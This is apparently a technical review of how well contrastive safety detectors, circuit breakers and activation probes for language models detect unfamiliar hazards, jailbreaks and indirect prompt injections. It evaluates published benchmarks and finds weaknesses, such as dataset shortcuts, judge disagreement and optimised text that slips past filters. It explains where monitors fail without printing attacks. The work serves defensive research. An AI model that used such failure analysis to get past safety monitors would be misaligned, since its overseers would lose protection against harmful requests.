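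Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested this argument in two ways. First, they trained a large network on 180 of TinyImageNet's 200 classes, once with contrastive training and once with ordinary classification, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. In the plots, the unknown classes were next to known ones after contrastive training but spread evenly after ordinary training. Such plots can distort distances, and these show only a few classes, so they are weak evidence on their own.

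The second test compared AUC for two networks on three datasets, and ordinary training did better than contrastive training in five of the six cases. The exception was the small network on CIFAR-10, which also had trouble with the known classes. In that case, the benefit of organising the known classes better seems to have outweighed the pull. Earlier work had found that contrastive training improves the detection of novel images, so the effect probably depends on the network and the data.

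Sun and Li (2022), in *OpenCon*, showed that contrastive training can also keep new classes separate. Their method stores a prototype for each class, treats unlabelled images far from every known class's prototype as probably belonging to new classes, and pulls similar ones into clusters. On ImageNet, it was 11.9 points more accurate on new classes than the best earlier method. However, it needs unlabelled examples of the new classes during training. A company could collect these from its chatbot's traffic once a new hazard has appeared, but the method wouldn't help with the first cases.

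### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis offers a simple explanation for much of this. It holds that a network detects a new object mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because new ones are present. A network trained on cars and dogs has features for wheels, windows, fur and tails. A photograph of an octopus activates few of them, so every logit is low and the image counts as unknown, even though the network has no feature for tentacles.

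The weak activations that Vaze and colleagues used fit this explanation. So does the finding that blurring the main object in a photograph of a known class makes networks more likely to treat the image as unknown, although it contains nothing new. Training on extra labelled classes also improves detection, even when the score doesn't include those classes, presumably because it gives the network more specific features that can be missing.

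The hypothesis predicts two kinds of error. A dog half hidden behind a wall may count as unknown because too few dog features are visible. An octopus on a car may go unnoticed because the car activates all the features the network learned for cars. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) found that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new features, and reduced these misses by also measuring what the learned features did not capture.

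The network may already contain some of the missing information. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that training assigns small weights to features that don't help separate the known classes, which discards information that could reveal an unknown one. Combining the features from before and after this weighting improved detection of unknown classes on several kinds of network. Training with only two safety labels may discard even more of this information.

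If text detectors work in a similar way, a long, ordinary message with one dangerous sentence is like the octopus on the car. The teenager who asks how to live on one small meal a day may write a message full of familiar features, about meals, portions and parents. The danger comes from their combination, which the detector may have no feature for.

### Where "none of these" stops being an answer

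An image network trained on bird species can correctly label an octopus "none of these". A safety detector has to decide whether to flag a request, and "none of these" doesn't settle that, because the request could involve an unfamiliar hazard or an unfamiliar but harmless hobby. The known classes also differ, since a bird species is a fairly compact group, whereas "safe" covers recipes, tax questions, love poems and every other harmless request.

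In a hypothetical embedding space, safe training examples cluster on the left and unsafe ones cluster ten units to the right. A new hazard may land beside the unsafe cluster, beside the safe one or far from both. The table compares three rules for deciding what to flag, where "near" means within three units.

| New hazard's position | Distance to safe / unsafe | Flag if closer to unsafe | Flag only if near unsafe | Flag unless near safe |
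|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside unsafe | 9 / 1 | caught | caught | caught |
| Beside safe | 1 / 9 | missed | missed | missed |
| Far away, slightly closer to unsafe | 20 / 19 | caught | missed | caught |
| Far away, slightly closer to safe | 19 / 20 | missed | missed | caught |

Prototype detectors like Qiu and Li's generally use the first rule, which gives almost arbitrary results for distant requests. The second rule raises few false alarms but catches only hazards that resemble known ones. The third rule catches every distant hazard, but it also flags every harmless request in the same region. None of the three detects a hazard that the encoder places among safe requests.

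If a model trained contrastively on fraud but not blackmail places blackmail beside fraud, that is a failure on an open-set test but a success on a safety test. A poor open-set score on images therefore doesn't show that a safety detector will miss new hazards. Nor does a good score show that it will catch them, unless the detector treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe.

### Modelling only acceptable inputs

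Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector called T3 that has no unsafe cluster. It learns only from safe prompts and flags whatever departs from them, so every hazard is absent from its training. They argue that safe requests occupy a fairly concentrated region of embedding space and that attacks have to leave that region to work.

T3 starts with about 40,000 prompts from general collections of instructions and conversations. Three general-purpose sentence encoders, none trained for safety, turn each prompt into an embedding. T3 then draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to contain a fixed number of its nearest safe neighbours. It checks whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many.

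Conversely, it also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain the same number of neighbours from the batch of prompts under test. It then measures what share of the safe prompts fall inside the ball and whether any do. This gives four measures for each encoder, or twelve in all. A statistical model fitted to the twelve measures for safe prompts then scores how unusual the new prompt's measures are. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models, so the results below are ranges.

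On six collections of toxic and hateful text, T3's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. DuoGuard, a detector trained on harmful examples, scored between 0.79 and 0.89. T3 also reached at least 0.99 on prompts that break rules about computer code or human resources. Results on other collections varied much more.

| Source of harmful prompts | AUC of T3 | AUC of DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval (hateful tweets) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 |
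| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 0.82 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 0.68 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 0.80 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 0.84 |

T3 does best where the harmful prompts are a different kind of text from the safe ones. In these tests, the harmful prompts come from the named collection and the safe ones from T3's general mix of instructions. A detector can tell a hateful tweet from a request to summarise an article without detecting any hate, because one is a tweet and the other an instruction. A fair test would add harmless tweets. The results in fourteen languages have the same problem. A detector trained on English safe text separated harmful prompts in Japanese or Polish from a general set of safe prompts, but we would need to know how it scores harmless prompts in Japanese and Polish to tell whether it was detecting harm or language.

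XSTest and BeaverTails seem closer to how a new hazard would look in ordinary wording, and the detector trained on harm is clearly better on them. Simpler measures of distance from safe text did worse still. One standard measure had an AUC of 0.23 on XSTest, so a random harmful prompt was rated more typical than a random safe one about 77% of the time, probably because many harmful prompts are short, plain questions, while safe prompts vary widely.

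Ganguly and colleagues also tested HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 separated 46 such prompts from ordinary safe ones with an AUC of 0.98. This is promising for detecting attacks designed to look innocent, but the test included no harmless questions in the same style. T3 may have detected only the phrasing, in which case it would also flag a real chemistry student who writes that way.

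### False alarms and quiet misses

Two experiments drew the safe and harmful examples from the same source. One used pairs of chatbot replies from the hh-rlhf dataset, in which people had marked one reply in each pair as better. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. The two replies in a pair often differ by only a few words, and many of the "safe" ones contain profanity, so this is an extreme case.

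The other test used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, along with toxic prompts. T3 scored 0.91 to 0.93, about the same as DuoGuard, but for this test it had trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept a particular kind of alarming but harmless text if developers supply examples, but not how it would treat the programmer who asks how to kill a Python process if the safe data contained nothing similar.

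Ganguly and colleagues define their main error rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures better fit the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. On the HILL test, for example, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. If that reading is right, T3 missed 22% to 25% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts while flagging 5% of its harmless ones, compared with 15% missed by Llama Guard. Flagging 5% of harmless messages would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million, far too many for a monitor that blocks requests, though perhaps not for one that only sends them to a second check that uses little compute.

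Another problem is that T3's low error rates depend on the other prompts in the test batch. With all four of its measures, the error rate on several benchmarks was between 0.1% and 1.6%. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measures that use those other prompts, it rose to between 21% and 35%. These two measures help most when a batch contains many similar harmful prompts, as a benchmark does.

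Suppose the batch and the safe collection contain 1,000 prompts each, and the ball around a new prompt grows until it contains five neighbours from the batch. If the batch includes 500 hateful tweets, the ball around one of them fills up with other tweets and probably contains no prompts from the safe collection, which would be highly unusual for a harmless prompt. If the batch instead contains one question about hiding skipped meals and 999 ordinary requests, the ball around that question has to grow until it contains five ordinary requests, and by then it also contains about five prompts from the safe collection, as it would for a harmless question. The first cases of a new hazard would arrive one at a time among ordinary traffic, so the higher error rates may be more realistic.

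T3's AUC on WildGuardMix was between 0.86 and 0.90, but the test did not separate unusual prompts from harmful ones. It also counted harmless prompts as harmful if they were written in an adversarial style. Flagging a harmless story framed like a jailbreak therefore counted as correct, even though it would be a false alarm for a chatbot's user.

Developers can reduce false alarms by adding more unusual harmless text to the safe collection, such as crime fiction, medical forums and security research. But this also enlarges the region that T3 accepts. Adding posts from people recovering from eating disorders would help T3 accept harmless questions about the illness, but would probably also move the teenager's question further inside the accepted region. Ganguly and colleagues propose using T3 for clear outliers and sending requests near the boundary to a slower model that reasons about intent.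 The teenager's question may not reach that second model, because it resembles ordinary diet advice and could lie well inside the boundary.

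## Direct tests of contrastively trained safety models

T3 learns its boundary from safe text alone. A contrastive detector also learns from harmful examples, which gives it some basis for distinguishing dangerous unfamiliar requests from merely unusual ones. A few published experiments test such models on data unlike their training data, but most change the source or format and keep roughly the same hazards. Qiu and Li report the most detailed results for text, using their prototype detector.

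### The pair loss and the prototype score

Qiu and Li trained a separate copy of their sentence encoder for each of four datasets, using about 16,000 pairs of texts each time. A pair matches if both texts are harmful or both are benign, and is mismatched if it contains one of each. Similarity again runs from −1 to 1. The loss for a batch is

loss = log [ 1 + Σ exp(λ · (mismatched similarity − matching similarity)) ]

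where the sum runs over every combination of one mismatched pair and one matching pair, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises a wrong order. Suppose that a batch contains one pair of each type and λ is 10. If two fraud requests have a similarity of 0.6, while a fraud request and a bread recipe have a similarity of 0.8, the loss is log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. If training moves these similarities to 0.9 and −0.5, the loss falls below one millionth.

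The loss is lowest when every matching pair has a similarity of 1 and every mismatched pair has a similarity of −1. It therefore favours class collapse, like the losses discussed earlier, and it does not depend on the type of harm.

The detector turns the cosine distances (1 minus the similarity) to the nearest harmful prototype, h, and the nearest benign one, b, into a score:

score = exp(−h/T) / [ exp(−h/T) + exp(−b/T) ]

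where T is a temperature. With T = 0.5, a request at h = 0.2 and b = 1.0 scores 0.83. Qiu and Li tuned T on the same validation data as the cut-off.

### Results within one dataset

Before safety training, prototypes built from the original embeddings classified about 79% of WildGuardMix's test prompts correctly. Fine-tuning raised this to 94.1%, with an AUC of 0.986. Accuracy rose by 16.5 points on WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised prompts, and by 18.0 points on TomGibbs, which contains multi-turn attacks written in simple word-substitution ciphers. The smallest gain was 9.1 points on BeaverTails, which pairs questions with a chatbot's answers.

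On the three larger datasets, Qiu and Li's ordinary classifier was at most 1.8 points more accurate than the prototypes, even though it used 36,000 additional labelled examples. Evidently, distance between the fine-tuned encoder's embeddings was enough to distinguish the classes. Fine-tuning helped the classifier less, by 3.8 to 12.6 points, presumably because a classifier can pick out the useful directions in the original embeddings, while a distance rule combines them with less useful ones.

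High scores here are only modest evidence of generalisation. For WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, Qiu and Li pooled the published training and test sets and split them again at random, so the test examples come from the same sources and cover the same hazards as the training examples. For TomGibbs, they kept all examples with the same goal in one split, so the test goals were new. The AUC was still 0.96, but the ciphers and the general kinds of harm had appeared in training.

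TomGibbs also helps test whether the detector reacts to vocabulary, because some of its harmless conversations contain toxic words. In the turn-by-turn replay, where each score covered everything the user had written so far, the prototype detector flagged none of the 168 entirely harmless conversations but 72 of the 160 harmless ones with toxic vocabulary. The detector therefore still seems to rely on alarming words, even though the dataset labels both groups benign. Part of the effect may come from the replay, since the opening turns of a harmless conversation can look worse than the whole. Even so, the detector might flag a programmer's harmless question about killing Python processes.

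### Twelve transfers between datasets

Qiu and Li then took the detector trained on each dataset, with its prototypes and cut-off unchanged, and tested it on the other three. The table gives the AUC for every combination of training and test dataset. Where the two are the same, the result is from the previous tests.

| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
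| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| BeaverTails | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| TomGibbs | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The mean over the twelve transfers is 0.77. On average, the detectors flagged 33% of safe examples and missed 26% of harmful ones. These error rates would be too high for practical use, but they don't necessarily mean the detectors failed to recognise new hazards.

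The mean is also somewhat too high. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompt texts, so training a detector on one includes part of the other's test set. The two transfers between these datasets have by far the highest scores, and without them the mean falls to 0.73.

The low scores on BeaverTails come from a difference in labeling. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak label the user's request, whereas BeaverTails labels the question and answer together. If somebody asks how to steal a car and the chatbot declines, the pair can be safe in BeaverTails even though the question alone would count as harmful in the other two datasets. A detector trained on requests will probably flag that pair, which counts as an error on BeaverTails even though it is correct by the standard the detector learned.

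For example, if 80% of the unsafe question-answer pairs and 50% of the safe ones began with a harmful question, a detector that recognised harmful questions perfectly but ignored the answers would have an AUC of 0.65. That is close to the 0.63 for the transfer from WildJailbreak to BeaverTails, although the true shares in BeaverTails may be quite different.

Format explains some of the other losses. The detector trained on BeaverTails missed 58% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak while flagging only 13% of the harmless ones. On TomGibbs, it flagged 64% of the harmless prompts. A cut-off chosen for question-answer pairs seems too high for the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak and too low for the ciphers in TomGibbs. The detector also had trouble ranking the examples, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72.

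Hazards probably differ among the datasets as well, but the pooled transfer scores can't show whether the losses fall mainly on unfamiliar ones.

### Did contrastive training help the transfers?

These tests would not show what the contrastive step contributed even if the labels and formats matched, because Qiu and Li measured the original encoder only within each dataset. Its prototypes might have scored above or below the fine-tuned encoder's mean of 0.73 on the ten transfers without shared prompts.

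Subtracting the fine-tuning gains from the published accuracies gives the original encoder's accuracy with prototypes from the dataset under test, which allows a rough practical comparison.

| Test dataset | Original encoder, local prototypes | Fine-tuned on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79% | 67–73% |
| WildJailbreak | 79% | 61–64% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 61–69% |
| TomGibbs | 72% | 70–77% |

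The last column excludes the two transfers with shared prompts. The original encoder does better in eight of the remaining ten. It has the large advantage of labelled examples from the target dataset, so this result doesn't show that contrastive training hurts transfer, but it suggests that a developer facing a new kind of data would gain more from labelling some of it than from fine-tuning on an existing collection.

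Qiu and Li emphasise that their prototypes transfer better than the classifier, with a mean accuracy 1.6 points higher. Most of this difference comes from the detectors' different cut-offs and hardly any from a better ranking of requests, since the mean AUCs differ by only 0.006. At their cut-off, the prototypes flag fewer safe examples than the classifier (33% against 47%) but miss more harmful ones (26% against 17%).

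They also compare their detector with Meta's Llama Guard 3, which they used without adapting it to the four datasets. The prototype detector's AUC was 0.17 to 0.31 higher, but it had trained on examples from each dataset. The comparison is fairer on the ten transfers without shared prompts. The prototype detector did better in six of these and worse in four, with an average AUC of 0.73 against 0.69 for Llama Guard on the same targets. This is respectable for a small encoder, but the results come from a single random seed, and a difference of this size could partly be luck.

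### What the cluster scores measure

Qiu and Li also used silhouette scores to examine the shape of the embedding space. The score for each example is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Scores range from −1 to 1, with values near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and values near 0 for overlapping groups.

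After fine-tuning on WildGuardMix, the silhouette score for harmful against benign examples was 0.91, which means an example was on average about ten times as close to its own class as to the other. When Qiu and Li divided the harmful examples into clusters, the score for those clusters was only 0.22, so the average distance within a cluster was nearly four-fifths of the distance to the nearest other cluster. The pattern was the same on BeaverTails, with scores of 0.80 and 0.12.

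These numbers are consistent with partial class collapse but don't prove it. There are no scores from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the original encoder separated the harmful examples any better. An algorithm also chose the clusters from the embeddings alone, so they may correspond to types of hazard, such as fraud and weapons, or just to prompt length.

Qiu and Li then tried to give the harmful class more structure. They regrouped the harmful embeddings into clusters and trained the encoder to pull members of the same cluster together and push different clusters apart, while keeping harmful and benign examples apart as before. They repeated this five times. On WildGuardMix, the silhouette score within the harmful class rose from 0.22 to 0.89, but the score for separating harmful from benign examples fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The prototype detector's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961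 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails.

The pair loss explains why this can happen. In the original training, a fraud request and a weapons request formed a matching pair. If the clustering puts them in different groups, they become a mismatched pair, just like a fraud request and a bread recipe, so the loss no longer pulls fraud closer to weapons than to bread recipes. This phase also seems to have used no pairs of two benign examples, in which case the loss didn't pull benign examples together either.

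The classifier's performance fell less, with its AUC on WildGuardMix dropping only from 0.987 to 0.979. It can still fit a boundary around a scattered harmful class, whereas the nearest-prototype method depends on the distances that the refinement disturbed.

This refinement might hurt detection of unseen hazards more than familiar ones, because each familiar hazard has its own prototypes. That is a guess, since Qiu and Li tracked the refinement only within each dataset. They suggest training for both goals at once and weighting them according to detection performance. This would avoid treating two harmful requests as unrelated.

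### New concepts with their names supplied

A test on text-to-image generators comes closer to measuring performance on new kinds of harm. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, introduces a filter that checks prompts against a list of forbidden concepts, such as "murder". Blacklists that search for exact words miss paraphrases, so this filter compares the embedding of the prompt with the embedding of each concept.

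Liu and colleagues collected 723 harmful concepts and used 578 of them for training. For each concept, a language model wrote prompts that depict it, then rewrote them to remove only the harm, for example by changing "a man gets killed" to "a man gets kissed". The contrastive loss uses the concept's name as the anchor, pulling the harmful prompt towards it and pushing away the harmless rewrite and prompts about other concepts.

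The training leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged and adjusts only a small layer on top. This layer uses attention to weight each word of the prompt by its relevance to a given concept. For the concept "murder", most of the weight in "a man gets murdered" should go to the last word. The filter blocks a prompt if it lies close enough to any concept on the list.

The other 145 concepts appeared only in the tests. The table gives AUC for three versions of the prompts. In the last version, an optimisation procedure replaced the harmful word with text that has nearly the same effect on the encoder.

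| Harmful prompt | Latent Guard, training concepts | Latent Guard, new concepts | CLIP alone, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the concept | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.733 |
| Contains a synonym | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.596 |
| Contains optimised text | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.560 |

The scores hardly fall for new concepts, and the test includes a comparison with CLIP, which Qiu and Li's transfers lack. With the same encoder and the same unfamiliar concepts, the contrastively trained layer raises AUC by 0.21 to 0.36. This is good evidence that contrastive training can teach something that carries over to new concepts.

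Training teaches the filter to match a prompt to a named concept. During the test, the filter's list contained the names of all 145 new concepts, so the operator had already identified each harm and lacked only training examples of it. In actual use, a teenager may ask about hiding skipped meals before anyone has thought to add disordered eating to the list.

Liu and colleagues also tested the filter on two outside collections of prompts after removing random parts of its concept list. With the full list, accuracy was 79% on one collection and 70% on the other. It fell to 60% and 63% with half the list, and to 55% and 56% with a tenth of it. If the layer had learned a general sense of harm, the remaining concepts should have made up for more of the missing ones.

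An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with Latent Guard's architecture and training data scored 74% and 65%. It doesn't need a list of banned concepts, and it did worse than Latent Guard with the full list but better than Latent Guard with half of it. The simpler classifier may therefore be the better choice for hazards that nobody has named.

The concepts are also much narrower than the hazards on a safety benchmark. The unseen concepts include "shoot", and the training list very probably contained other kinds of violence. The same language model wrote the prompts for both sets in the same format. A stricter test would remove every violent concept from training and then test on all of them.

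When Liu and colleagues trained without any safe prompts, AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.61 on synonyms of new concepts, but only from 0.94 to 0.81 on prompts that explicitly contained a new concept. Without close safe rewrites such as the "kissed" version to push away, the layer can probably match prompts to concepts by topic and other incidental content. This is consistent with the theoretical argument that hard negatives discourage reliance on surface correlates, but the experiment also removed the unrelated safe prompts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives.

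Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the embeddings appears to show a general separation between safe and unsafe prompts, which they call surprising because the loss does not directly train for it. But they gave the layer the correct concept for each prompt when making the plot, so the separation may only reflect whether the prompt contains the concept it was compared with.

### Contrastive methods inside a language model

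Contrastive methods can also use the activations of the model they protect. Qiu and Li cite one such method, from Hua and colleagues' *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2026), for models that take both images and text. It scores an input by comparing the activations it produces with those of benign and malicious examples. The tests use attack types missing from training, so they vary how the attack is presented rather than the hazard.

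Other methods change the activations themselves. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) fine-tuned language models so that their activations are disrupted when they begin to produce something harmful. The training uses one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary conversations. For a harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the original model's activations and the new model's, with a minimum of zero. For an ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations, which preserves the model's normal behaviour.

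Simko and colleagues point out that this amounts to an early form of contrastive loss. However, the loss only compares each text's representation in the old model with the same text's representation in the new one. It never compares a harmful text with a harmless one, or two harmful texts with each other. RepBend, a variant by Yousefpour and colleagues, adds a term that draws harmful activations together. The triplet defence adds another term that separates harmful activations from benign ones.

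| What the loss encourages | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign activations stay near their old positions | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful activations leave their old positions | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful activations gather together | no | yes | yes |
| Harmful activations stay away from benign ones | no | no | yes |

RepBend also rewards distance without a limit, which makes its training hard to balance. In tests by Simko and colleagues, the RepBend version of Llama 3 8B solved 49% of school mathematics problems, compared with 75% for the original model. The version trained with the triplet defence, whose margin limits the rewarded distance, solved 74%.

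The low attack success rates for the triplet defence depend on which automatic judge scores the replies. When the version with generated hard negatives was attacked through its input embeddings, StrongREJECT, which rates how useful a harmful reply is, counted 5% of the attacks as successes, while the judge from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, counted 76%. Simko and colleagues attribute much of the gap to replies that begin by agreeing and then turn into nonsense, which HarmBench's judge tends to count as harmful. StrongREJECT's figure is probably closer to the practical danger, but the model has clearly not learned to recognise and refuse all of these requests.

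Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with probes trained on the same data, which gives some idea of how much changing the activations adds. They set the probes' thresholds so that each version of Llama 3 refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests. Averaged over five tests, four of them attacks, the original model complied with 32.6% of harmful requests. A linear probe reduced this to 9.0%, a small neural network probe to 6.8%, and circuit breakers to 3.1%. Probes on unmodified activations therefore provided much of the protection. However, the attacks did not specifically target the probes, and attacks that did might succeed more often.

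### Capital letters and translations

Simko and colleagues tested how well these defences generalise to new input and output formats. They took 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, altered the capitalisation at random and translated the texts into five languages. They measured how far each defence moved the activations for the altered text, relative to how far it moved them for the plain text.

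Suppose a defence moves the model's activations by 10 units for a plain harmful request, 9 for a recapitalised version and 6 for a translation. The test divides the movement for each altered version by the movement for the plain request and keeps the smallest ratio, here 0.6. It then averages these ratios over all requests and over the model's layers. A result of 1 would mean that even the worst alteration did not reduce the movement.

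Measured by cosine distance, circuit breakers scored 0.49, RepBend 0.64 and the triplet defence 0.66, or 0.70 with hard negatives. Simko and colleagues also tested their loss with parts removed, which helps explain the improvement. Without the two added terms, it scored 0.54. Adding the term that draws harmful activations together raised the score to 0.64, and adding the one that separates them from benign activations raised it by only another 0.02. Pulling all harmful texts toward the same representation seems to help the model treat a translation like the original, but it could also erase differences among hazards.

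A ratio of 0.70 is not a detection rate, and it doesn't measure how often the altered requests succeed. The measure also covers only harmful text, so a defence that moved every translated sentence, harmful or not, could score well while making the model useless in those languages. The test changes the format of the requests but keeps the hazard the same.

### Safe and unsafe states in reinforcement learning

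Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have used contrastive encoders to recognise dangerous situations. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, trained one on images of small grid worlds that the program must cross without stepping into lava. The encoder groups the embeddings of states where the next move could be fatal and separates them from those of safe states by a margin. The program explores freely unless a new state lies close to remembered unsafe ones, in which case a second check examines the proposed move. The layouts vary, but lava is the only hazard, so the tests can't show whether the encoder would recognise others. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a network without contrastive learning to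 predict how many steps remain before a failure. They trained it on a simulated robot that presses buttons and reused it on one that travels to a target. They report that the safety information transferred well, but both tasks involved avoiding dangerous regions. Distance to failure applies to any hazard, though the network still has to learn from experience what failure looks like.

### Training on one category of harm

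None of the experiments so far removes a whole hazard from contrastive training and then tests on it. The closest is a smaller experiment in which Zou and colleagues divided their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each, and tested every model on all six categories, averaging over the same six attack methods. Each model was therefore tested on five categories left out of its circuit-breaker training, which is harder than leaving out only one.

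Each model protected strongly against the category of harm it was trained on. How well it protected against other categories depended largely on how close they were to that one. A model trained on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities generalised better than one trained on cybercrime alone. Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second language model, Mistral 7B.

This dependence on closeness would be expected if the training captures features that related harms share, and it counts against the idea that one kind of harm is enough to teach a model about all of them. It also fits how Zou and colleagues describe their method. They argue that a developer need not foresee every attack, because different attacks lead to the same harmful output, but does need training data that covers a well-defined set of harmful outputs. By that account, the method should generalise to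 new ways of asking for harms in that set, but not necessarily to harms outside it.

The broad category may have had an advantage because its more varied examples weakened the influence of each topic's vocabulary, as in the earlier calculation. Or it may have contained requests much like those in the test categories, since cybercrime is itself illegal. One could distinguish between these explanations by removing the close matches and giving each model the same number of examples.

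The experiment also measures how often attacks succeed rather than how well a detector ranks requests. A model could resist attacks in an untrained category because it breaks down on anything unfamiliar, and only false refusals of harmless requests about the same topics would reveal this. Llama 3 had also already learned to refuse many kinds of harmful request. Even without circuit breakers, it complied with only 12% of plain harmful requests, so some of the protection on untrained categories comes from that earlier training.

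## Activation probes tested on datasets and attack types left out of training

Probes help separate the effect of contrastive training from the effect of the safety labels. Like a contrastive detector, a probe learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe, but training it doesn't change the language model's activations. The model was trained to predict text and answer users, not to sort requests by harm, although chat models do get some training in refusing harmful ones. The contrastive loss therefore can't be the cause when a probe fails on unfamiliar data. If the probe succeeds, the language model already represented the relevant difference between safe and unsafe requests.

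Results from probes are also a reasonable guide to detectors built on sentence encoders. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes on 15 chat models and compared them with classifiers that used sentence embeddings of the same examples. On reworded prompts, probes that read the activations at the end of the user's request did about as well as the embedding classifiers.

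### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" covers direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret such as a password, and indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool result that an AI agent reads. The harmless samples include office emails and ordinary instructions. For each sample, he recorded a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. He then trained a linear probe on these activations.

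Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled samples at random into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. The training data therefore includes closely related samples from the same dataset for nearly every test sample. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin merged one small dataset into a near-identical one, then trained 17 probes, each with a different dataset left out, and tested each probe on its left-out dataset. The table gives AUC for his four main models.

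| Language model | Random split | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe misranked one in 250 pairs of malicious and harmless samples with a random split, but one in 11 when the test dataset was left out of training. The probe did no better on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUC of 0.910. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unseen datasets.

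The left-out figures pool scores from 17 different probes, so they also drop when one probe scores everything in its dataset too high or too low. But some probes ranked examples poorly even within a single dataset. Among the six datasets that contain both classes, AUC ranged from 0.66 on BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, to 0.99. The failures also differ between language models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool results, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

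### What a probe gains by recognising the dataset

Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that can identify one of them can also label its samples. Some of the mixed datasets are lopsided too, and BIPIA is 95% malicious. Based on the published counts, always choosing the more common label in a sample's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. The Llama probe was 81.8% accurate on datasets left out of training.

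A sample's source dataset is easy to identify from a model's activations. Fomin trained a second classifier to do this with Llama, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a harm probe on an early layer separated two collections of harmless text with an AUC of 0.87, but it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of only 0.64. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.93 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, so the choice of layer matters a lot.

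A probe can misclassify text from a dataset left out of training when that text resembles other datasets. The Llama probe trained without the Enron emails flagged 17% of them, compared with at most 8% of any other harmless dataset. One likely reason is that most of the remaining emails in its training data came from attack collections.

One-sided datasets are only part of the explanation. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training. A probe can learn quirks that separate the two classes within one dataset, for instance if the attacks and harmless prompts came from different sources. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone, and that on some of them a probe is close to its best AUC after 32 examples. They built new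 data from pairs of prompts that share almost all their words. One pair consists of a request for a home printer that produces passable twenty-pound notes and a harmless request about stage money.

### Which features depend on a dataset

To identify the shortcuts described earlier, Fomin calculated a retention score for each feature:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with every dataset)

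If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 in most of the retrained probes and 0.06 in one of them, its retention is 0.06 / 2.0, or 3%. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights fall below the 50% cut-off. Eight of these were active about as often on harmless samples as on malicious ones. The other six, including one with a retention of 3%, were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious samples, so they look like real signs of an attack until a particular dataset is removed from training.

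Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. If they did, deleting them should have helped, but when he deleted all the identified shortcuts, the average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry much the same information and take over.

The measure may also count some real signs of attack as shortcuts. Six of the 14 depend on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password, which supplies nearly all of the benchmark's attacks of that kind. A feature that responds to requests for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects the attack rather than the dataset's formatting. When only one dataset covers a kind of attack, leaving it out removes both the source and the attack type, so the result can't show which caused the drop.

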